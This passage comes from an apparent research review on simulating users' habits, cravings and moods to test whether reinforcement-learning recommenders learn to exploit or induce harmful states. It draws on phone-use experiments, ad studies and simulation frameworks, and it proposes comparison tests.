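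The slow fade also matters for the choice of discount factor. Suppose a simulated user sees 100 items a day and the recommender has a discount factor of 0.99 per item. Engagement a week from now then counts less than a thousandth as much as engagement now, so the recommender would get almost no reward for building a habit that lasts for weeks, even a very profitable one.

### People foresee the habit but don't plan around it

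A user in Becker and Murphy's model would start cutting down before the bonus began, because a smaller habit stock makes it easier to earn the money later. According to the fitted model, a user who planned fully would have cut their use by about 16 minutes per day while waiting. In the second half of the waiting period, real users cut their use by only about 2 minutes per day, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

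Participants predicted that the bonus would cut their use by 52 minutes, close to the actual 56, and that part of the reduction would persist. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people are aware of habit formation but choose as if they weren't paying attention to it. This supports the simpler rule in which use follows the habit stock directly.

Participants with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users protect themselves by no longer visiting when they forecast that a session will leave them worse off. An error of 4 per cent wouldn't weaken that protection much, but it is easier to forecast minutes of use than whether those minutes will be worthwhile.

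### Time limits and the 31 per cent estimate

To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave a random 60 per cent of participants the option to set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people couldn't raise a limit when they reached it. Most could postpone it, some only after a delay. In the last three weeks of the 12-week test, 78 per cent still had limits tight enough that they would have restricted their earlier use. Access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, and people were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep them for three weeks.

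In the fitted model, people choose in the moment as if an hour of use were worth $1.09 more than they would have judged beforehand. The temptation parameter captures this difference and plays the same role as Gruber and Köszegi's θ. Removing this temptation would reduce long-run use by 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent. About half of the reduction would be immediate, and the rest would come as the habit stock shrank.

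The second half is a projection. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks. The main estimate assumes that they removed all temptation. Under that assumption, the fitted model implies that the reduction should have grown to about 33, 38 and 41 minutes in the next three periods, but it had shrunk to 19 minutes by the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that people may have lost motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. But the limits may have removed only part of the temptation, in which case the true share would be higher. Most of the researchers' alternative assumptions also gave higher estimates.

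About half of the time that people saved with limits moved to other apps on their phones, where they were less likely to have set limits. The bonus caused no detectable shift to other apps. A simulator that covers only one platform would miss such shifts, so the modeller has to decide what leaving the platform means for the user before counting it as a benefit.

Giving every simulated user the average level of temptation would also be misleading, because the population would then contain none of the people most at risk. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the experiment, reports that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

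### Minutes and what people say they want

The survey before the experiment directly compares engagement with people's stated wishes. About 42 per cent said they used their phones the right amount. Almost all the others wanted to use them less, by an average of 34 per cent. The gap differed between apps. The average participant wanted to cut Facebook use by 22 per cent, leave email, news and maps unchanged, and spend slightly more time on music and podcasts.

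A simulator that counts watch time would give the same reward for a minute on Facebook as for a minute on a podcast, but these answers suggest that the two deserve different welfare scores. The answers are close to Anwar and colleagues' distinction between temptation and enrichment. However, they are about whole apps, and a recommender chooses between items within an app. To set the temptation value for a particular kind of video, a researcher would have to ask people about that kind of video.

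Reducing use improved well-being only slightly. The bonus raised an index of subjective well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, while the limits raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.04. The evidence for the bonus's effect is also fairly weak after correction for the number of outcomes tested (adjusted p-value of 0.09). People reported better concentration and less distraction, but their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The policy brief compares these results with two experiments in which people deactivated social media accounts. Four weeks without Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a later test with five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05.

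None of this determines the size of the direct harm from a craving stock, written earlier as −hS. Allcott and colleagues say their data can't separate this term from people's ordinary taste for social media. After a longer period of lower use, people might gain peace of mind or miss contact with friends, so h could even be negative. They estimate the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, which excludes any such long-term effect.

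The brief also compares that loss, about $20 billion a year for all American users, with estimates of the value that people get from individual platforms, which range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. A welfare measure that only subtracted points for compulsive use would therefore omit the larger benefits. These figures describe adults in 2020, during the first months of the pandemic and before much of the growth of short-video feeds. The brief notes that newer features may have changed the kind and amount of addictive use.

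### Slow changes on search and video platforms

Researchers at Google have measured how users change over months, though mainly in response to ads. In an ordinary A/B test, one group sees the current system and another sees a new version. If the second group clicks less, the new version may be less attractive, or it may have changed its users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separate these explanations by giving both groups the same system after the test. Any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw earlier. The weeks after Allcott and colleagues' bonus ended serve the same purpose.

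This method gives no results until the test ends, so the Google researchers added another comparison. Each day they picked a new random group of users who normally saw the old system and showed them the new one for that day only. Both this group and the long-term group saw the new system, but only the long-term group had grown used to it, so the difference between them showed how users were changing while the test was still running.

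Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' inclination to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−rt))

The same learning rate r fitted all ten reasonably well. Treatments usually lasted about three months, which indicates how slow the process can be. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) finds that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drove the change, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. Bad ads made people less inclined to click later. This supports the Choc-Kale model's assumption that poor content can lower later engagement, and it gives a speed for the decline.

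However, the curves describe averages, and very different users can produce the same average. If every user loses a tenth of their remaining interest in ads each week, average interest falls by 10 per cent in the first week and 19 per cent by the end of the second. The average falls identically if a tenth of the users who are still interested suddenly lose all interest each week. A recommender could detect a gradual decline and respond in time, but it would have no warning of a sudden one. Mladenov and colleagues, whose simulated user follows a smooth curve, acknowledge that such aggregate curves can hide much less smooth changes in individuals.

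For recommended videos, the closest evidence comes from *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018), the source of the slow response to varied recommendations that Mladenov and colleagues cite. Determinantal point processes are a mathematical way of choosing items that are individually good but not too similar. The slow response supports including a slow state in a simulator, but doesn't identify the state. Users might have discovered new interests, become less bored or come to trust the recommendations more, and a recommender would influence each of these in different ways.

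Short tests can underestimate slow effects. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) warns that many companies run experiments for only days or weeks. On the audio service it studied, listeners' sensitivity to the number of ads was about three times what a month-long test would have measured. A simulated listener fitted to the first month of data would be far too tolerant of ads.

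Results from one platform may not apply to another, especially when the studies measure different things. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media or do they* reports that the median value people place on Facebook hardly differs between users who see ads and users who don't. Wernerfelt, a researcher quoted in the article, expects other kinds of advertising to give different results. The value people place on Facebook is also a measure of welfare, whereas the studies of search and audio ads measured behaviour.

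### How quickly people come to like or tire of something

Laboratory studies give some idea of how fast tastes respond to exposure. Curmei and colleagues reviewed the psychological evidence before writing their equations and identified the studies closest to recommendation.

| What people saw or heard | Exposure | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Products in various proportions | Each additional showing | +0.2 on a 7-point scale |
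| The same, with attention drawn to their unfamiliarity | Each additional showing | +0.03 on a 7-point scale |
| A sticker on an everyday object | Three days | −4.5 on a 100-point scale |
| An image from a web search | Six views of 10 seconds | −1.75 to −7.75 on a 100-point scale |
| A song | From 10 seconds to one minute in | −15 on a 100-point scale |
| A painting | Three views of 15 seconds | About −12 on a 100-point scale |

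The first two rows can help set k, the step size in the mere-exposure equation. Suppose a person starts at 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, and repeated exposure would eventually bring them to 7. If the first showing raises their rating by 0.2 points, k is about 0.067 and half the gap closes in 10 showings. If it raises their rating by 0.03 points, k is 0.01 and closing half the gap takes 69 showings. Both values of k are close to the range that Curmei and colleagues simulated.

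But the conversion depends on where the person starts. For someone already at 6, a rise of 0.2 would mean a k of 0.2. The product ratings also measure how attractive people found shapes in pictures. They don't show how long the liking lasts or how much more of a video someone would watch as a result.

The remaining rows show the opposite pattern, at very different speeds. Happiness ratings fell 15 points in 50 seconds for the song and 4.5 points in three days for the sticker. The first drop may reflect boredom within one sitting, and the second may reflect getting used to a possession. To represent both, a simulator needs at least two adaptation rates, one for changes within a session and another for changes between days. Because the ratings are self-reported happiness, they bear more directly on welfare than on engagement.

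### Mood and craving from day to day

Craving may change too quickly for three-week averages to capture. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) describes craving and self-control as fluctuating across everyday situations, and argues for continuous monitoring for that reason. Allcott and colleagues' habit stock represents a slower process, and a simulator could need both craving and habit stock.

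Their experiment also collected some more frequent reports. For nine weeks, participants received three text messages a week with questions such as whether they had used their phones mindlessly in the past day or had found it easy to control their screen time. Both the bonus and the limits improved these answers. The study combined these reports with objective measurements of phone use, which the phones logged throughout.

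The published comparison shows that reducing use improved people's sense of control. A recommender's incentive to exploit a state depends on the reverse effect, which is how much longer someone stays when their control is weak or their mood is low. In the survey before the experiment, many participants said they often used their phones to relax before sleep or to distract themselves from anxiety. This suggests that bad moods can increase use, but doesn't measure by how many minutes. Even a correlation between daily mood and use wouldn't establish the size of the effect, because a lonely evening could cause both low mood and more use.

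For the two-mood user, a modeller needs to know how many minutes people watch in each mood and how each kind of item changes their next mood. The experiments described here measured neither. To measure the first, researchers would have to change people's moods without changing the feed, and to measure the second, they would have to assign items at random and then ask people how they feel.

None of these experiments shows a deployed recommender responding to an individual user's mood or craving. Google's advertising system comes nearest to responding to a latent state. In 2011 Google changed its ad ranking to account for the long-term effect of ads on users, and it later halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years. In that case, people measured an average loss of interest in ads across many users and then altered the system to prevent it.

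## How far the results depend on modelling choices

Experiments on real people give a rough estimate of how quickly one kind of habit changes, but almost nothing comparable for mood, so researchers must still choose most of a simulated user's equations. According to *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), such choices critically affect the results of recommender simulations. Winecoff (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, argues that researchers use such varied approaches, and explain their methods so little, that their results are hard to interpret, generalise or replicate.

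Whether a trained recommender exploits or induces a state depends most on seven modelling choices: how the state affects behaviour, how fast the state changes, whether unhappy users can leave, what the recommender observes, the discount factor, the learning algorithm and how harm is defined.

### Link, speed and discount factor

One formula covers three of these choices. Suppose an item adds one unit to a latent state, the state fades by a share δ at each step, and each unit changes engagement by k minutes per step. For a recommender with discount factor γ, the later effect of that item is worth

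k × γ / (1 − γ(1 − δ))

minutes today. The table gives the number that multiplies k.

| Share of the state that fades per step | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.7 | 9.1 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 8.3 | 49.7 |

The sign of the link k determines the direction of the effect, so the recommender gains by building up a craving when k is positive and by preventing fatigue when k is negative. A state that changes more slowly or a higher discount factor only strengthens the effect, so neither by itself makes a simulation more or less alarming.

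Small changes in k can still reverse the result. If showing the item loses the recommender 1 minute now, doing so leads to a net gain in only one of the nine cases when k is 0.1, and in three when k is 0.2.

The choice of discount factor can determine a simulation's result. In a bachelor's dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pantea (2022) trained recommenders in RecSim on users with drifting interests. Each user starts a session with 500 units of time. Watching an item uses up time, but a high-quality item gives a little back, so a recommender could lengthen sessions by favouring quality. None of the learners did this, and average quality stayed close to 0.67 whichever algorithm chose the items. Pantea concludes that the algorithms behave myopically with a moderate discount factor.

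The experiments used only one discount factor, γ = 0.5, at which even a perfect learner would have ignored quality for most of the session. Quality affects engagement at the end of the session, because the time an item gives back makes the session longer. Random recommendations earned 424 units of engagement per session from items about five units long, so a session must have lasted around 85 items or more. At this discount factor, engagement ten items away counts for less than a thousandth of immediate engagement. The dissertation recommends trying other discount factors. Pantea also drew each item's quality independently of its topic, so there was no generally better topic to steer users towards.

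### How users choose and whether they can leave

The link from state to behaviour includes the rule users follow to pick an item from a list. Most simulations apply the same rule to every user. *From Monolith to Mosaic* (Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, 2025), a second Delft study, tested 14 such rules against the films that 2,461 MovieLens users rated over two years. It ran each rule with five recommenders and checked how closely the genres in each simulated history matched those in the real one.

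Under every recommender, a rule that picks the top recommendation about three quarters of the time was the best fit for more users than any other rule, but still for only 19 to 26 per cent of them. Another rule, which spreads choices more evenly down the list, was the worst fit for 33 to 70 per cent. But when Ungruh and colleagues counted how often a simulated user picked a film that the real person had watched that month, this second rule did significantly better than all the others for three of the five recommenders. A researcher could therefore justify either rule, depending on which test they chose.

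Giving each user their own best rule improved the genre match only slightly, from 0.873 to 0.878 with one recommender. Some of this gain may come from hindsight, because the researchers chose each user's rule using the same two years of data they tested it on.

These simulated users have no mood or craving, but the same problem applies to them. Suppose half of all users have a k of 0.2 and the other half a k of 0, the multiplier is 9.1, and showing the habit-forming item loses 1 minute. If a simulation gives everyone the average k of 0.1, the later gain is only 0.91 minutes, so the recommender doesn't show the item. With the real mix, the gain is 1.82 minutes for the susceptible half, and a recommender that can tell the two groups apart will show them the item.

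Some findings change little when the simulated users follow a different rule for choosing items. Yao and colleagues measured a jump in popularity at the first recommendation of 33.5 percentile points for users who picked at random, 33.8 for users who favoured items higher on the list, and 37.5 for users who always took the top one. The share of users who were then led to ever more popular items varied more, at 41 per cent for the first two groups and 31 per cent for the third.

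Letting users leave can matter more than any other choice in the model. Suppose each item yields 4 minutes and users otherwise never leave. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, keeping a user is worth about 400 discounted minutes. Now suppose a unit of craving adds 0.1 minutes per step but also makes the user unhappy and so more likely to leave. If the chance of leaving rises by about 1 in 4,000 per step, the whole gain is cancelled. With γ at 0.9, the chance must rise by about 1 in 360 to cancel it.

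Few experiments could measure an effect as small as 1 in 4,000, but setting it to zero is also an assumption, and it favours harmful policies. A simulation without an exit can also err in the opposite direction. If craving makes people less likely to leave, the simulation omits one of the main ways the recommender is rewarded for creating craving.

### What the recommender can observe

A recommender can calculate a hidden state from its records only if they go back far enough. *RecSim NG* includes an example in which the recommender sees the last 15 items a user consumed, and versions in which it sees fewer or more. For a user with a steady habit, 15 items account for 79 per cent of a craving stock that fades by 10 per cent with each item, but only 14 per cent of one that fades by 1 per cent. The recommender would have to infer the rest from the user's behaviour.

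Short records therefore make a recommender less likely to exploit a slow state, but they don't prevent it from inducing one, because it can build up a craving in every user without knowing who already has one. In the two-mood example, hiding the mood even made inducing more attractive.

### Null results and built-in results

If a trained recommender does no harm, it may be because it learned very little. In Pantea's experiments, for example, the FullSlateQ algorithm learned a separate value for each of the 90 possible ordered pairs of items, while SlateQ learned one for each of the ten items. On users with fixed interests, FullSlateQ earned 424.6 units of engagement, almost the same as the 424.2 from random recommendations, while SlateQ earned 463.2. A researcher who had tried only FullSlateQ might have decided that training could not increase engagement in this environment.

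Late rewards make harmful long-term strategies harder still to find, as they did for the better policy in the Choc-Kale model.

Results also depend on how a learner explores. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In one, users grow to like topics they see often but get bored if a topic appears too many times in a short period. The ranking of the recommenders changed with the amount of data they started with, and adding exploration helped some algorithms more than others. None of the recommenders planned ahead, and even the "oracle", which could read users' true ratings, picked the best item for the current step. The experiments therefore couldn't have shown a recommender deliberately changing users' tastes, although those tastes do respond to recommendations.

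A researcher can check whether the learner missed a harmful policy by writing that policy by hand, for example one that shows habit-forming items for the first 50 steps, and measuring its reward. If it earns more than the trained policy, the incentive exists and the learner missed it. If it earns less, that particular policy isn't worth learning with those settings. In a small simulation, the researcher can also calculate the best policy exactly.

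The same calculation shows when a positive result is built into the simulation. If k, δ and γ already make the habit-forming item worth showing, any competent learner will learn to show it. Training can still show how many users the recommender needs to learn this from and whether it can learn it from clicks alone, but it can't provide evidence that real people have such a k.

### What counts as harm

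The definition of harm doesn't affect what the recommender learns unless it is part of the reward, but it can change the conclusion. Suppose one policy lowers every user's mood by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another lowers the mood of five users in a hundred by 0.8 and doesn't affect the rest. The second policy is less harmful if harm is measured by the average drop in mood (0.04 against 0.05), but more harmful if it is measured by how many users lose more than half the scale (five in a hundred against none). The number of "addicted" users in the Milan-Bicocca studies similarly depended on definitions.

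The results also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is people who never use the platform, the harm attributed to the recommender includes harm that random recommendations would also cause. Using random recommendations as the baseline excludes that harm, but it can make a platform full of harmful items appear harmless.

### A test for exploiting and inducing

Several simple comparisons, used together, can show whether a policy exploits states that users are already in or induces those states. No published study appears to have run all of them on simulated users with a mood or craving.

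In the first, the researcher creates twins by copying a simulated user mid-session, setting one twin's mood to low and the other's to normal, and leaving their visible histories identical. The next recommendation should be the same for both, because the recommender's input is the same. If it differs, the simulator is leaking the mood state to the recommender. Both sessions then continue with the same random numbers, so any difference in later recommendations comes from the recommender reacting to the low twin's behaviour. To find out whether that reaction is harmful, the researcher reruns the low twin's session with the items the normal twin received and compares the low twin's welfare scores in the two runs.

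Next, the researcher trains one recommender with signals of the state, such as survey answers, time of day or a long interaction history, and another without them. If the recommender with the signals gets more engagement and leaves users worse off, it is probably exploiting the state. If users do worse with the recommender that lacks the signals, it is more likely inducing the state, because it can't target users who are already in it.

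Comparing discount factors (γ) shows whether a recommender gives up engagement now for a later gain. A myopic recommender can exploit a state it can detect, but its objective doesn't reward accepting an immediate loss. If only the far-sighted recommender shows items that lose engagement at first and worsen the user's state, this suggests that it is inducing the state rather than only exploiting it. The highest γ should be large enough for the state to matter, which means about 0.99 for a state that fades by 1 per cent per item. The comparison also needs intermediate values, since fatigue and craving can dominate at different horizons.

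The last comparison retrains the recommender on altered users. In one version, the user's state still changes at random, and the changes happen as often and last as long as before, but items no longer affect it. In another, items still affect the state, but the state no longer affects engagement. The table shows what to expect in each version if a harmful policy appeared with the original users.

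| Reason for the harmful policy | Still learned if items don't affect the state? | Still learned if the state doesn't affect engagement? |
|---|---|---|
| Inducing | No | No |
| Exploiting | Yes | No |
| Side effect of showing popular items | Yes | Yes |

The state needs to keep varying in the first version. If the researcher freezes every user in a good mood, the policy can no longer exploit moods or induce them, and the test can't tell the two apart. A user with two states needs a separate version for each. In the Choc-Kale model with craving, for example, cutting satisfaction and craving at once would remove both the reason to serve Kale and the reason to build a craving.

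### Repeating the test over many users

These results all come from one set of equations, so the researcher has to repeat the tests with other sets. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) presents simulation as a way to encode a wide range of assumptions about users and study the system under each.

Testing every combination of modelling choices takes many training runs. The researcher can compare definitions of harm without retraining, by scoring the same runs in several ways. The other six choices, with three settings each, give 729 combinations, or 7,290 training runs if each is run ten times. This is feasible when the simulated users are made of a few equations. At PsyBer-Agent's price of about $4.45 per thousand sessions, however, a training run of 100,000 sessions costs $445 and the full set about $3.2 million. A sensible compromise would be to search with simple users and then check a few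 important cases with expensive ones.

In a precedent from health apps, Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024) designed *reBandit*, an algorithm that decides twice a day whether to send young adults a message meant to help them use less cannabis. Before a trial with real people, they tested it on 15 kinds of simulated population, combining three strengths of the messages' effect with five settings for habituation, in which frequent messages make users less responsive. Habituation depends on a weighted average of the messages sent at the last six decision points, so it builds up when messages are frequent and fades when the app stops sending them.

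The next table shows the average total engagement per user over 30 days when the messages have a minimal effect. The pooled algorithm learns one model for all users, while reBandit also learns how each user differs.

| Habituation | reBandit | Pooled algorithm | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.5 | 127.8 | 127.8 |
| Weak, in half of users | 127.2 | 126.6 | 126.5 |
| Weak, in all users | 126.0 | 125.8 | 125.2 |
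| Strong, in half of users | 123.2 | 123.2 | 119.0 |
| Strong, in all users | 119.6 | 119.6 | 110.3 |

With no habituation, reBandit beats random messages by only 0.7 points, so learning when to send messages seems to add little. With strong habituation in everyone, it beats random messages by 9.3 points, but its lead over the pooled algorithm disappears. Ghosh and colleagues explain that they added the same kind of negative effect to all affected users, which made the population more uniform and left less to personalise. They point out that habituation might make real people differ more, in which case reBandit's advantage could grow. The table's results therefore reflect both habituation and how the researchers modelled it.

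Both learning algorithms are bandits, which can't plan for the later effects of habituation, so the researchers subtract a penalty from the reward each time the algorithm sends a message. The app is meant to reduce cannabis use, but the scores measure engagement with the app. The 15 variants therefore test whether the algorithm still performs well when the simulation changes, but they don't test whether users get better.

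The results of such a grid are best reported case by case. A harmful policy that appears in 30 per cent of the combinations doesn't necessarily have a 30 per cent chance of appearing on a real platform, because adding more users with strong cravings to the grid would raise the share of combinations in which it appears.

### Letting data narrow the choices

In *RecSim NG*, the researcher writes the simulated user as a set of probabilities, so the software can calculate how likely a recorded sequence of clicks would be under any given settings. It can then estimate which hidden states and settings could have produced the clicks, and how uncertain those estimates are. A researcher could train recommenders on simulated users drawn from these estimates, so that plausible combinations of settings appear more often, instead of treating every combination alike.

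One example gives each user a satisfaction state. Satisfaction tends to rise when the best item on the new list suits the user better than the best item on the previous list, and to fall when it suits them less. Users with low satisfaction are less likely to pick anything, and they effectively drop out if the lists stay poor. The researchers generated clicks from these simulated users, fitted a second model to the clicks, and recovered each user's interests and sensitivity.

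The test conditions were favourable because the second model used the same equations as the first and the researchers gave it direct observations of satisfaction. With real people, the equations could be wrong and satisfaction would be hidden. The software can measure uncertainty about a model's settings, but it can't be used to show that a rival model is better unless the researcher has included that rival.

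Equations that sound alike in words can create very different incentives. Suppose that any improvement in the list raises satisfaction by a fixed amount, regardless of its size, and any decline lowers satisfaction by the same amount. A recommender could then keep users satisfied by repeatedly making four slight improvements followed by one steep drop. If the change in satisfaction is instead proportional to the change in quality, this pattern gains nothing, because the drop cancels the four rises. A grid should therefore vary the form of the equations as well as the numbers in them.

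Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) warn in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* that a user model trained on data from one policy often can't predict what people do under another. This is a further limit on training recommenders with simulated users fitted to logs. They therefore used data from several policies to simulate new YouTube Music users choosing their favourite artists, and report that their simulations reliably predicted how new algorithms performed with real users.

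Hsu and colleagues estimated a hidden state, what new users really liked at the start, from what those users listened to in the following weeks. This works for musical taste, which changes slowly, but a bad mood on the first day leaves much less trace in later listening.

A recommender in training can stray far from the logged data. If the fitted user model wrongly predicts long sessions after twenty sad videos in a row, the recommender is likely to learn to show such runs. The researcher can check how often the final policy produces sequences that are rare in the logs, and treat results that depend on those sequences as guesses.

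### The case for extreme users

Yao and colleagues, by contrast, argue that building realistic simulated users is at least as hard as building good recommenders, and that simple ones designed to probe a single behaviour can reveal more. In their example of a food recommender, only a few people may be prone to skipping meals for dessert, but it is still worth knowing whether the recommender would encourage them, which a simulation of the average eater would not show.

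Some simulated users had a very strong liking for popular items, and others had an equally strong aversion. The two groups' first picks from the production recommender's lists differed greatly in popularity. But over the next 50 steps, the recommender tended to move users against their preference, so the groups ended closer together than they had been after the first step. Users with moderate tastes would have shown this pattern much less strongly.

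Yao and colleagues score existing recommenders, but researchers could also train a recommender on extreme users, starting with one who develops cravings easily, never tires and never leaves. If a capable recommender doesn't learn to induce a craving even in this user, something in the training method must be preventing it. If the recommender does induce one, the researchers can weaken the craving step by step until the recommender no longer learns the harmful policy. This gives a threshold that they can compare with evidence about real people, and it needs far fewer runs than a full grid.

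No grid of simulated users can cover all the ways real people behave, because researchers can vary only what they have thought of. A real craving may depend on loneliness, sleep or friends in ways that none of the equations include. Ungruh and colleagues tried 14 rules for something as simple as picking a film, and each was the best fit for only a minority of users. Adding extreme users doesn't help, because they follow the same equations and any error in them remains.

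A simulation can show what a training method is capable of even if its users aren't realistic. If a recommender rewarded only for watch time learns, from clicks alone, to make even one simulated user crave videos, then nothing in the method stops it from doing the same to a person who responds similarly. But a method that harms no one in a grid of simulated users may still harm people whom the grid leaves out.

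This reply applies only to the method the researchers trained. Training a table of Q-values on a user with two moods may produce a strategy that a large neural network would miss when choosing among millions of videos, or the network may learn one that the table can't represent. A platform could reduce this uncertainty by running its own training code on a few extreme simulated users.
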